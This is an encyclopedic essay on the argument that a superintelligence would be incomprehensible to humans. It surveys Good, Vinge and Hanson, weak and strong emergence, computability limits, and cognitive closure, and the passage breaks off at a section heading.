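# Would a superintelligence be incomprehensible to humans? The strong emergence argument and its critics

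## The claim and the terms it depends on

The technological singularity is the supposed point at which smarter-than-human intelligence appears and changes the world beyond what earlier models can describe. Most accounts of it centre on a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. It might be a computer program, a network of machines, or a human brain with artificial additions. Some writers who expect a superintelligence also believe that no amount of study or patient explanation would help people understand it, because a human mind could not hold its thoughts. This is a stronger claim than that it would be hard to understand, as quantum mechanics is for most students.

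One argument that humans could not understand a superintelligence draws on emergence, the philosophical term for the way a large-scale pattern or property arises from simpler parts. According to the argument, a superintelligence would be a new level of organisation that nobody could reduce to anything human thought can analyse. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "understand" and "emerge" mean, and writers on the singularity have often used both words loosely.

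### From Good's explosion to Vinge's wall

People expected superhuman machines before anyone claimed that such machines would be incomprehensible. The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design one better than itself, which could then do the same. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

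Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition makes sense only if people could understand at least some of what the machine told them, and Good did not conclude that they would be unable to understand the machine. He also thought that nobody could design one without first learning more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and his paper offers a theory of how groups of brain cells store memory and meaning.

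The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Good's passage at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He traced the word "singularity" to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken of technological change approaching a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of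 the singularity.

Vinge's best-known phrase, an "opaque wall across the future", began as an observation about his fellow writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may bring. He reported that they had once been able to set the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but that their most careful extrapolations now led to it in the near future. This is a remark about forecasting, and writers may be unable to forecast further for many reasons.

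Elsewhere in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge makes a different and bolder suggestion. He uses "weak superhumanity" for a human mind that merely runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for something more than speed. (These terms are unrelated to weak and strong emergence, defined below.) He found it hard to say what strong superhumanity would consist of, but he thought the difference was profound. He asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would ever arrive at a human insight, which is a question about which thoughts a mind can have at all. Vinge does not derive this suggestion from the failure of forecasts. He wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen in the weeks after the singularity.

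### The milder claim of 1998

Five years later, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the claim. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that 13 did, and that Vinge answered them before two weeks of open debate on a mailing list in September 1998. Vinge was used to hearing doubts about whether machines could ever match human minds, but the most common objection in this discussion was to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

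In reply, Vinge reduced his position to two points. A few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of his claim and still thought it very credible. Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition, and that he had found a more level-headed picture of superhumanity increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. In one version he sketched, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's but sit on top of an enormously richer unconscious, so that the creature would resemble a human being with extraordinarily good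 intuition.

In *Singularity*, a posting to the same list, Hanson (1998) found it hard to object to the milder wording, "qualitatively less understandable", and criticized the timing instead. He wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that a billion years of technical progress might produce minds and societies we now find very difficult to envision. He disputed that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machine.

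But Vinge had not given up the stronger claim. He said in his replies that his intuition still favoured it. In *Singularity*, a message of 19 September defending that term against the rival word "horizon", Vinge (1998) wrote that the change would very likely be as large as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, "or a goldfish". The innate flexibility of the human mind could absorb earlier technological horizons, but he expected this one to be qualitatively greater. He allowed that people whose own minds had been augmented might cope with it easily. The claim is therefore about humans with brains of the present kind.

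### Three claims under one word

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and one of the thirteen commentators, pointed out that people were using "singularity" for at least three things. He called the first verticality, meaning technological progress so fast that its curve on a graph looks almost like a vertical line. The second is superintelligence, the creation of minds that surpass human ones. The third is unpredictability, the claim that beyond some date people can foresee nothing, or almost nothing. Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and the third did not, we should say that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about it. He regarded this as a question about words, but worth settling so that people did not misunderstand each other.

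The three claims do not imply one another. A superintelligence might arrive in a world where factories, experiments and laws still take years, so that progress speeds up only moderately. Progress might also be very fast but in a predictable direction. And a society without superintelligence can be unpredictable, as the Europe of 1920 would have been to a forecaster in 1910. Vinge replied that he considered verticality only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. He reasoned by analogy with earlier accelerations. Natural selection tests designs in the world, at the world's pace. Humans can test possibilities in their heads, which is several orders of magnitude faster, and machines that run such tests faster still should produce another jump. This argument concerns speed and does not support the claim of unpredictability. Bostrom doubted that claim because he thought much about a superintelligence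 would remain foreseeable.

Later writers have continued to separate these ideas. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity and argued that their strong claims tend to contradict each other. For instance, someone who describes in detail how an intelligence explosion would unfold cannot consistently claim that nothing about it can be known. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the singularity hypothesis, understands the singularity as a break in history after which our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents. His definition includes neither unpredictability nor incomprehensibility. A person can accept everything Good said about the explosion, and most of what Vinge said, and still reject the claim that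 humans could not understand what came out of it.

### Four ways of failing to understand

The word "incomprehensible" conflates at least four different failures. One is a failure to predict what a system will do. Nobody can predict the roll of a fair die, although there is nothing mysterious about how it tumbles. Another is a failure to analyse how the system works. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some seventy years, confident that it would reduce fever, before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how the drug acts in the body.

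A more serious failure is being unable to grasp an idea even when somebody teaches it. A two-year-old won't understand what a mortgage is, however simply a parent explains it. The last kind of failure is not knowing what it is like to be in a certain state. A person born without a sense of smell can learn the chemistry of coffee and still not know how coffee smells.

None of these failures implies the others. People can analyse how a die lands without being able to predict the result, and they could predict aspirin's effects before they could analyse them. Failing to analyse something also doesn't mean being unable to grasp the explanation, since pharmacologists had no special trouble understanding Vane's account of aspirin once they had it. The two-year-old who cannot grasp a mortgage can predict quite well when the parent who pays it will leave for work. An engineer may be able to trace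 every operation of a computer that is checking a mathematical proof without understanding the mathematics. The person without a sense of smell can predict which coffee other people will prefer, explain why, and follow any lecture on the subject. Knowing what a state is like guarantees little else, since most people know what it is like to recognise a friend's face but few can say how the brain does it.

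Vinge's formulations describe different kinds of failure on this list. The opaque wall is a failure of prediction. The question about the fast dog concerns ideas that a mind could not grasp however it was taught, and the claim of incomprehensibility is only as dramatic as it sounds if it means this kind of failure. "Qualitatively less understandable" could refer to any of the four, which may be why so many of his critics accepted it. Evidence for one kind of failure is easily mistaken for evidence of another. For example, if an AI system surprised its makers, they did not predict what it did, but they might still be able to follow an explanation afterwards.

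### Reduction and weak emergence

The argument from emergence also depends on the idea of reduction. To reduce a system is to explain its properties wholly by its parts and the rules that govern them. For example, the pressure in a bicycle tyre comes from air molecules striking the inner wall, each with a tiny force. A physicist who knows how many molecules there are, how heavy they are and how fast they move can calculate the pressure, and nothing about it remains unexplained.

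Often the step from parts to whole is much less obvious. The standard illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970. It runs without players on a grid of square cells, each either live or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. At each step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead, and there are no other rules.

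Suppose that five cells are live at the start and the rest of the grid is dead. Numbering the columns from the left and the rows from the top, the first four steps go like this:

| Step | Live cells (column, row) |
|---|---|
| 0 | (2,1), (3,2), (1,3), (2,3), (3,3) |
| 1 | (1,2), (3,2), (2,3), (3,3), (2,4) |
| 2 | (3,2), (1,3), (3,3), (2,4), (3,4) |
| 3 | (2,2), (3,3), (4,3), (2,4), (3,4) |
| 4 | (3,2), (4,3), (2,4), (3,4), (4,4) |

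In the first step, the live cells at (2,1) and (1,3) die because they have only one live neighbour each. The other three live cells have two or three and survive. The dead cells at (1,2) and (2,4) come alive because each touches exactly three live cells. By step 4 the original shape is back, one column further right and one row further down. On an otherwise empty grid, the shape repeats this cycle for ever, travelling diagonally at one cell every four steps. Players call it a glider. The rules of the game contain nothing about gliders or movement of any kind, and the cells only switch on and off without changing position.

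David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, uses gliders in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002) to distinguish two notions of emergence. He calls a high-level phenomenon weakly emergent when truths about it are unexpected given the principles of the lower level. The glider qualifies because few people reading Conway's rules for the first time would guess that it exists. Yet it follows from the rules and the starting position just by counting.

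Defining emergence by what people expect is awkward because the same pattern may surprise a beginner but not an expert. Chalmers recognized this in a 1990 note he attached to the paper, which describes this sort of emergence as "a psychological property". In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau avoided the problem with a stricter test. He counts a large-scale state of a system as weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the small-scale rules and starting conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. The lone glider may not pass this test, because a player who has worked through four steps can work out where it will be after four million without simulating the rest.

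Another five-cell pattern, the R-pentomino, fits Bedau's test better. It grows into a sprawling, irregular pattern, throws off several gliders, and settles down after 1,103 steps. Nobody has found a way to derive that number without running the game. Richard Guy, a colleague of Conway's, first noticed a glider while following this pattern. It makes sense to count both the merely surprising cases and those derivable only by simulation as weak emergence, because in both the rules and the starting position determine everything that happens later.

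### Strong emergence

A strongly emergent phenomenon would also arise from a lower level, but truths about it would be, in Chalmers's words, "not deducible even in principle" from truths about that level. Even a being with unlimited powers of calculation, given every fact about the parts, could not work them out, so the obstacle is not the limits of present science or of anyone's patience.

The idea goes back to the British emergentists, a group of philosophers that included C. D. Broad, who gave it a classic statement in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). In one example, he argued that a chemist who knew everything about silver and chlorine separately, and about how each behaves in other compounds, still could not deduce the properties of the salt silver chloride. The chemist would have to make some and observe it. Soon afterwards, physicists learned to apply the new quantum mechanics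 to chemical bonds, and in 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used it to calculate how two hydrogen atoms hold together. Few philosophers would now offer a salt as a case of strong emergence. Broad had good grounds for saying that no chemist of his day could make the deduction, but on this evidence he was wrong to conclude that none ever could.

Strong emergence is also easy to confuse with a more ordinary kind of irreducibility. Biologists and psychologists describe learning without mentioning protons, and learning might exist in a universe without protons, so people often say that the laws of learning do not reduce to the laws of physics. Chalmers grants that this kind of irreducibility is interesting, but it is compatible with every particular case of learning being deducible from the physical facts about the animal. If "irreducible" means only that a higher-level description is more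 general or more convenient, then even a spreadsheet program, which office workers understand well, is irreducible to the circuits it runs on.

Chalmers believes there is exactly one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness, by which he means that there is something it is like to be a given system. He argues first that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains could not, it seems, deduce what it is like to see red. Second, it seems coherent to imagine a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. Many philosophers reject one or both arguments. If Chalmers is right, the truths that cannot be deduced are truths about experience, the same kind that the person without smell is missing. The scientist has no comparable difficulty working out how the brain processes colour or what people will do when they see it.

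Chalmers distinguishes this from a second possibility, in which a new kind of behaviour emerges. Parts in certain arrangements would move in ways that do not follow from the laws for the parts and the starting conditions. Philosophers call this downward causation, because the large-scale arrangement would affect how the small parts move. Chalmers finds the idea coherent but does not know whether it occurs in nature. If it does, he thinks quantum mechanics is the most likely place, because on some interpretations measurement follows its own law.

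In both forms of strong emergence, the emergent phenomena still follow laws. On Chalmers's account, the lower level systematically determines a strongly emergent phenomenon through an extra law of nature, which nobody can derive from the laws for the parts and which has to be found by observation. Broad called these "trans-ordinal laws" and thought humans could discover them. On his view, a chemist could not deduce the properties of silver chloride without making a sample, but after making one would know what to expect of the next.

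## The strong emergence argument, step by step

If a superintelligence were strongly emergent, someone who knew every fact about its parts still could not work out what it would be able to think or do. From there it can seem a short step to the conclusion that humans could never comprehend it. Put as strongly as possible, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The singularity will produce an intelligence at a new level, which arises from the interaction of simpler parts.
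2. That intelligence will arise by strong emergence.
3. Nobody can reduce what is strongly emergent to the level below it.
4. Human cognition either belongs to that lower level or can analyse things only by reducing them.
5. Therefore humans cannot comprehend the intelligence.

No published work appears to make the whole argument, so this version is a reconstruction. Premise 1 and the conclusion come from Vinge's bolder statements about the singularity, and premises 2 and 3 come from the British emergentists and their successors. Premise 4, that understanding a thing means taking it apart, is an assumption people often leave unstated.

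The closest thing to a public statement of the argument is an explainer on the technology news site Verdict. It describes superintelligence as what would result if the algorithms of human-level AI were to "self-organise into a new whole on a separate scale". Its conditions for emergence are several interacting components, small changes with disproportionate effects, a separation of scales, and order without central control. It adds that such a system's behaviour "might be opaque even to its developers". But the article never specifies strong emergence, and most philosophers would call its examples, ant colonies and the wetness of water, weak emergence. It also leaves open whether human-level AI would meet the conditions.

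Other writers apply similar ideas to current language models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) treats emergent phenomena as "brute empirical facts" that form a new order with its own laws, and links our failure to understand these models to reductionist assumptions that the models cannot satisfy. This view comes close to premises 2 to 4, though the paper warns readers not to take its phrase "creation without understanding" literally. Some prominent researchers go further and call language models an "emergent intelligence", a description that *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) disputes.

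### Two readings of "the level below"

The level below a superintelligence could be the machine's own components, such as circuits, numerical settings, or thousands of copies of a program exchanging messages. It could also be the human minds and networks from which the intelligence grows. Which level someone means depends partly on how they expect the singularity to happen. *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 essay collection by Eden, Moor and colleagues, distinguishes a scenario in which software minds improve themselves from one in which people enhance their own abilities until they are no longer human. In the software scenario, the lower level consists of machine components. If one person's brain is enhanced, it consists of neurons and implants. Human minds become the lower level only if many people are joined in a larger system, as in Vinge's suggestion that a computer network might wake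 up together with its users.

If the parts belong to a machine, humans are not part of the system, so Premise 4 depends on its second half, the claim that humans can analyse a system only by reducing it to its parts. If the parts are people, the first half becomes relevant. A neuron cannot follow the conversation it helps to produce, and perhaps a person could not follow the thoughts of a network he or she belonged to. The comparison is imperfect because a neuron understands nothing, whereas an investor can be part of a market and also study it.

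The argument must use "lower level" in the same sense throughout. Suppose someone defends premise 2 by saying that nobody could deduce the intelligence from its circuits, and premise 4 by saying that human minds belong to the lower level. In the first claim, the lower level is the circuits, and human minds are not among them. The two claims therefore concern different levels, and no conclusion follows from combining them.

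### Whether intelligence comes in levels

The usual case for premise 1 rests on Good's chain of machines, each of which designs a better one. Chalmers (2010) shows how quickly such a chain could grow. Suppose each machine needs two years, by its own internal clock, to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The first successor takes two years. The next takes one, because its designer works at double speed, and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so the chain would run through infinitely many generations in that time. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop it before then.

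But however long the chain grows, each link adds 10 per cent to the same quantity. Ten generations would multiply intelligence by about 2.6, and a hundred by nearly 14,000, but we can't tell from either figure when a different kind of mind begins. Some writers doubt that a single scale of intelligence exists. On his website The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly compares the idea that AI will climb past humans rung by rung to the discredited idea that evolution is a ladder from fish to people. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* instead describes an AI that combines superhuman insight with errors few humans would make, sometimes within a single field. Such a mind might well baffle people, but not because it was on a higher level.

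Computability theory, the study of which problems programs can solve, offers a more exact notion of level. Its best-known result concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. Often the answer is obvious. A program that prints "Hello, world!" once will stop, while one that keeps printing it as long as 1 equals 1 will not. Other cases are as hard as unsolved problems in mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A beginner could write a program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first exception. Anyone who knew whether that program halts would know whether the conjecture is true.

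In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Suppose that such a program existed, and call it H. A programmer could then use H to build another program, D. When D receives the text of a program, it runs H to check whether that program would halt if given its own text, and then does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it loops forever if H outputs "halts", and halts if H outputs "loops". H is wrong in either case, so no such program exists.

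The Czech computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann used this part of mathematics in 2012 to study the limits of intelligence. He modelled a mind of fixed size as a machine with finitely many internal states that turns a stream of inputs into a stream of outputs. He modelled an evolving mind as an unending sequence of such machines, each of which keeps some of the previous machine's states. The sequence need not follow an algorithm, because accident and evolutionary pressure may decide what comes next. Wiedermann and his colleague Jan van Leeuwen had earlier proved that such a sequence has the same computational power as a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that also receives "advice", which is outside information that may depend on how many input symbols the machine has read but not on which ones.

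With the right advice, a machine could even solve the halting problem. For programs and inputs of a given size, the advice would be the program and input that run longest before halting. The machine would run this pair alongside the pair in question. If the longest-running pair halted while the other was still running, the other would never halt.

Machines given more advice can do more, which produces infinite hierarchies in which machines at each level can perform tasks that those at lower levels can't. Wiedermann held that some level corresponds roughly to human intelligence, with infinitely many levels above it. This is perhaps the clearest explanation yet of what it would mean for a mind to be more than a faster version of ours.

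But Wiedermann concluded that machines would not reach the higher levels of this hierarchy. The proofs show that suitable advice exists but provide no way to obtain it, and faster hardware cannot replace it. Among simple Turing machines with five internal states, the longest-running one that eventually halts takes 47,176,870 steps. With six states the number is greater than 10 to the power 2,879, and as states are added it grows faster than any function a program can compute. Wiedermann expected future machines to solve the problems that humans can solve in principle, only much faster and more reliably. His hierarchy therefore makes premise 1 coherent but gives no reason to believe it. It also doesn't involve emergence, since a higher level does not arise from the interaction of lower ones.

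### From the halting problem to strong emergence

In *A Deductive Argument for Strong Emergence Based on The Halting Problem* (2025), Murialdo, Céspedes and Cifuentes assume that the universe is a computer, or a simulation running on one. They also assume that it can perform only a finite number of steps in its lifetime, and that nothing except random information enters it from outside. They find the limit on steps reasonable because physics seems to restrict how much information a region of space can hold, how fast matter can process it, and how long the universe can keep processing it.

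They first argue that some facts about programs lie beyond any calculation in such a universe. Let N be greater than the number of steps the universe can perform. Suppose every program that halts had a shortcut, a calculation of at most N steps that established that it halts. There are only finitely many calculations that short, so somebody with enough time could try them all. The program would halt if one succeeded and run forever if none did. That would solve the halting problem in general, which Turing showed to be impossible. So some programs must halt even though no calculation inside the universe could establish it.

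Yet someone inside the universe might still learn that one of these programs halts. Here Murialdo and colleagues draw on "MIP* = RE", a 2021 theorem by Zhengfeng Ji and four other computer scientists about interactive proofs, in which a person of limited ability tests the claims of somebody more powerful. To illustrate, they imagine that Alice, who is blind, holds two marbles that feel exactly alike. Bob tells her that they differ in colour. She puts them behind her back, either swaps them or leaves them as they are, and then asks Bob whether she swapped them. If he is bluffing, he has an even chance of being right each time, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, Alice can be almost certain that the marbles differ, even though she can't see the difference.

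The theorem replaces Bob with several provers who cannot talk to one another but share entangled quantum particles, whose measured states are correlated even at a distance. If a program halts, sufficiently powerful provers can convince Alice that it does, and the time she needs does not depend on how long the program runs. If the program never halts, the provers have very little chance of deceiving her.

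The next step replaces Alice with a robot built to flap a pair of mechanical wings whenever the test succeeds. Whether it flaps them depends partly on whether the program halts, which nothing in the universe could have calculated. Murialdo and colleagues call such a fact "ethereal information". They argue that a fact is strongly emergent if it can affect how a robot moves and nobody can derive it from the parts of the universe.

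Murialdo and colleagues give six conditions that together would be enough for strong emergence, and argue that the world meets five of them. People inside the universe can ask the question, it has an objective answer, nobody inside can derive that answer, evidence for it could exist there, and knowing it can have physical effects. The remaining condition is that the evidence actually appears without help from outside. For this, some person or machine inside the universe would have to know, without calculating, which programs halt, an ability they call "O". They think it unlikely that any human has it, and argue only that nobody has shown it to be impossible.

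Their main example of knowledge that people might discover but could not derive involves a man, John, who fears he is a Boltzmann brain, a hypothetical brain formed by chance from drifting particles, with false memories of a life. John therefore cannot trust his observations. But suppose he sends a random number to what seems to be a public computer network, which uses it to set a mathematical problem that is very hard to solve but easy to check. The network publishes a solution, and he verifies it in his head. A brain formed by chance would probably be too small to have solved the problem without his noticing, so John gains some evidence that there is a world outside him.

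The example requires eight assumptions, including that John can trust his own reasoning during the test. It is also very different from ability O, because John learns the answer by testing, much as scientists do, whereas a machine with O would simply know it. Murialdo and colleagues acknowledge that all their examples of this kind involve a conscious observer with private evidence, and that they have not proved that strong emergence exists.

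Murialdo and colleagues also use "strong emergence" in a weaker sense than Chalmers. By his definition, even a being with unlimited powers of calculation could not deduce a strongly emergent truth. They accept that whether a program halts probably follows from the basic facts and rules. A being with unlimited powers could therefore deduce it, so it is not strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense. The only obstacle for us is the finite size of the universe. A superintelligence with ability O would also be partly comprehensible to us. A person in Alice's position could not discover how it knew that a program halts, but she could test whether it was right.

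### Explanations and what they explain

Another argument for irreducibility starts from what it takes to explain something. In *On the Solvability of the Mind–Body Problem*, the physicist Scheffel (2019) relies on algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a set of data by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. Scheffel takes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin the principle that a theory must be simpler than what it explains. Suppose an experiment yields ten points on a graph. A polynomial with ten adjustable numbers can always pass through all of them, so finding one explains nothing. A parabola has only three adjustable numbers, so finding one that passes through all ten points is a real discovery.

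Scheffel then compares two rules for generating a sequence of numbers. In the first, each number is a constant A plus λ times the number before:

xₙ₊₁ = A + λxₙ

If A is 1, λ is 2 and the sequence starts at 1, it continues 3, 7, 15. Nobody has to work through the sequence to find a later term, because a formula gives it directly: the term after k steps is 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. The second rule, known as the logistic equation, looks hardly more complicated:

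xₙ₊₁ = λxₙ(1 − xₙ)

With λ at 3.9 and a start of 0.5, the next numbers are roughly 0.975, 0.095, 0.335 and 0.869. The sequence looks random, although the rule determines every term. For nearly all values of λ, no compact formula gives the term after k steps, so finding it means calculating all the earlier terms.

In a thought experiment, Scheffel puts a group of robots on an island and lets logistic equations partly control their joints. The designers want the robots to jump. They try many starting values, never find a combination that works, and give up. They leave the robots alone with random starting values, and when they come back, several are jumping over obstacles. The designers could build an exact copy of one of these robots or simulate it on a computer. Scheffel does not count either as an explanation, because the copy would be as complicated as the original. He concludes that people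 cannot always understand what they can build.

He believes the same holds for the brain, which has about 80 billion neurons, each receiving signals from about 7,000 others on average. A neuron fires only when the combined signals pass a threshold, so the network is far harder to analyze than the robot's joints. Scheffel infers that no theory simpler than the brain's own activity could explain consciousness. He also makes the stronger claim that consciousness is irreducible in itself as well as for us. In his view, reducing it to the activity of neurons would take more than the roughly 10¹²⁰ bits of information that physicists have estimated the observable universe can store. Like Murialdo and colleagues, he treats the capacity of the universe as the limit of what is possible in principle.

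The argument depends heavily on what counts as an explanation. The logistic equation fits on one line, and a very short program can use it to print a million terms. If the starting value is also simple, the sequence is about as compressible as data can be by the standard measure of algorithmic information. Scheffel reaches the opposite conclusion by also requiring an explanation to be explicit, meaning that it gives the result without going through the steps. Systems that fail this requirement but can be simulated by people are what Bedau called weakly emergent.

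Scheffel wrote about human consciousness, not superintelligence, but his reasoning would extend to any machine at least as complex as a brain. The machine would then be in the same position as other people, whose ideas we often grasp although nobody can explain them neuron by neuron. Scheffel calls even the robots' ability to jump "fully comprehensible to us", though the designers lack a theory of how these particular robots came to have it.

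### Emergence over time

The philosopher David Roden connects emergence with Vinge's singularity more directly than any of these writers. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), he asks what it would mean for our descendants to stop being human. He rejects the idea that all humans share an essence that posthumans would lack. Instead he describes a "Wide Human", a planet-wide network of interdependent people, domestic animals, languages, cities and machines. Even toothbrushes belong to it, because they cannot maintain or reproduce themselves without people. Something becomes posthuman if technical change allows it to leave this network and function on its own, or if it descends from something that did. In Roden's view, present-day AI does not qualify because people still have to build, maintain and power it.

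This is the most developed version of the human reading of "the level below". Posthumans would emerge from the whole network, and they might differ from us in ways that have little to do with greater intelligence. Roden imagines beings who share thoughts without language and who might no longer have beliefs that a sentence can express. He also mentions swarms of mobile processors whose experience involves no single self.

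Roden thinks such a break would be diachronically emergent, meaning that it would result from a process over time and that nobody could infer it from the starting conditions without letting the process run. Once people had observed one such break, however, they could predict others of the same type from similar causes. Roden cites Bedau's work on weak emergence here, and the idea doesn't require strong emergence.

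Roden also states that diachronic emergence has no implications for whether humans could interpret posthumans. He argues that a being could be incomprehensible to humans in principle only if the inability to understand it were part of a human essence, and there is no such essence. The technology that produced posthumans might also produce go-betweens able to think in both ways. This part of his case is weaker, because a limit on understanding could affect every person now alive without being part of a human essence. Nobody can hear a bat's highest calls, for example, and explaining that doesn't require an essence. Roden acknowledges that, depending on how the break occurred, posthuman thought might be incomprehensible to anyone who had not been similarly altered.

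### From irreducible to incomprehensible

Premise 3 is true by definition. The conclusion goes further and treats whatever people cannot reduce as incomprehensible to them. This idea dates back at least to 1920, when Samuel Alexander, one of the British emergentists, wrote that we must accept emergent qualities with "natural piety", as facts that admit no explanation. Murialdo and colleagues write, when discussing ability O, that we generally understand things by deriving them from the bottom up, and that this is impossible for anything strongly emergent. This is premise 4 almost word for word, but they state it in passing and do not defend it.

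*Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) follows the Brazilian scholars Vieira and El-Hani in rejecting the idea that a real emergent entity must be unexplainable. It counts formulating new laws and theories as explanation, along with derivation from existing laws. Scheffel's position also raises a problem for premise 4. He classes emergent phenomena with the basic laws of nature, such as the law of gravitation, as things that have no reductive explanation. Physicists can't derive the basic laws from anything simpler, but few people would say physicists find them incomprehensible.

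The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reaches the same conclusion without appealing to emergence. His paper *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) starts from the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks simple kinds of machine by the patterns they can recognise. For example, a machine with expandable memory can check whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long formula match, but a machine with a fixed number of states cannot, because it cannot keep count of how many are open. Yampolskiy argues that humans would similarly be unable to understand a superintelligence. He grants that theorists often equate people with unrestricted Turing machines, which are at the top of this hierarchy, and that no real superintelligence would have infinite speed or memory. His argument therefore depends on practical limits, which are a matter of degree.

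Anyone who prefers the argument from strong emergence must above all defend two steps. The first is premise 2, that a superintelligence would be strongly emergent and not just too complicated for anyone to predict without running it. The second is the inference from 3 to 5, that if nobody could reduce such an intelligence to its parts, humans could not comprehend it.

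## The comparison with dogs and Shakespeare

Another argument for incomprehensibility does not depend on emergence, so its defenders need not show that anything about a superintelligence is irreducible. A dog at a performance of *Hamlet* hears every word and may react to the sword fight, but it does not learn that a prince is putting off killing his uncle, and it has no idea that there was anything to learn. Humans may stand in the same relation to a superintelligence, and if so, we could see its best work without even feeling puzzled.

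The comparison is a claim about understanding ideas. A dog's owner could explain the plot of a Shakespeare play every evening for ten years, and the dog would understand it no better.

### Faster thought and better thought

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge used his question about the fast dog to separate two meanings of "a smarter mind". Such a mind may think the same thoughts as another in less time, or it may think thoughts that the other could never have. To illustrate speed alone, he imagined a prisoner whose masters think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would live through a year in about 32 seconds of the masters' time and a thousand years in less than nine hours. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free.

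Such a prisoner would be dangerous but comprehensible. If he is human, the masters could follow any page of his notes once they had studied the pages it builds on, though they would never catch up. In the 1998 debate that Hanson organised, Vinge made a similar point about uploads, copies of human minds running on a computer. He said fast uploads would look superhuman from outside but "would not become much greater within themselves".

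Vinge added that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up, which suggests that the limit is how the mind is organised, not how much time it has. More time can still improve the quality of thought to some extent. A chess player with an hour to think finds moves that the same player would miss in ten seconds, but the extra time doesn't help someone who cannot grasp how a knight moves.

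The choice of animal also matters. Vinge used both chimpanzees and goldfish, but our ancestors parted from those of chimpanzees some six or seven million years ago and from those of goldfish more than 400 million years ago. Chimpanzees make tools and keep track of allies and rivals. Arguing from goldfish leads to a much bleaker conclusion than arguing from chimpanzees, and Vinge offered no way to tell which animal better represents our position relative to a superintelligence.

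### Cognitive closure

Several philosophers had argued that human understanding has limits before Vinge wrote his essay. Colin McGinn supplied the usual term, "cognitive closure," in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A kind of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys may understand things that are closed to rats, and humans may understand things that are closed to monkeys. Something closed to one kind of mind can still be real, and another kind might find it simple.

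McGinn argued that humans cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness. He assumed that some natural property of the brain explains it, but thought we have no way to form a concept of that property. Introspection acquaints us with our experiences but not with the brain. Our senses show us the brain, but only as matter arranged in space, and no such arrangement seems to explain pain. Reasoning from what we observe in the brain leads only to more properties of the same sort. McGinn took this gap as evidence of a human limitation, whereas Chalmers takes much the same gap as evidence of strong emergence.

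The linguist Noam Chomsky had earlier divided the questions people ask into problems, which our minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. In one of his examples, a rat can learn many mazes but not one where the correct turn depends on prime numbers, because it lacks the concept. Chomsky argued that such limits come with our abilities, since a mind with no built-in limits would have no structure to learn with. The genes that cause an embryo to grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. Similarly, a child can learn a language from scattered examples only because the child's mind favours some grammars and ignores others.

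Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), where he called a mind "epistemically bounded" if there are truths it cannot entertain. He held that almost any serious theory of the mind implies such bounds. For instance, if people build all their concepts from a basic stock, they cannot have thoughts that require any other concepts.

Fodor's version fits the dog at the theatre better than McGinn's does, because the dog cannot ask what the play is about. The people in McGinn's argument can state the question they are unable to answer, so they know roughly what they don't understand. But none of these arguments defines the limits of human understanding precisely enough to show that a superintelligence's ideas would exceed them, since the only truths humans cannot grasp might be ones that no superintelligence ever needs.

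### What dogs grasp of language

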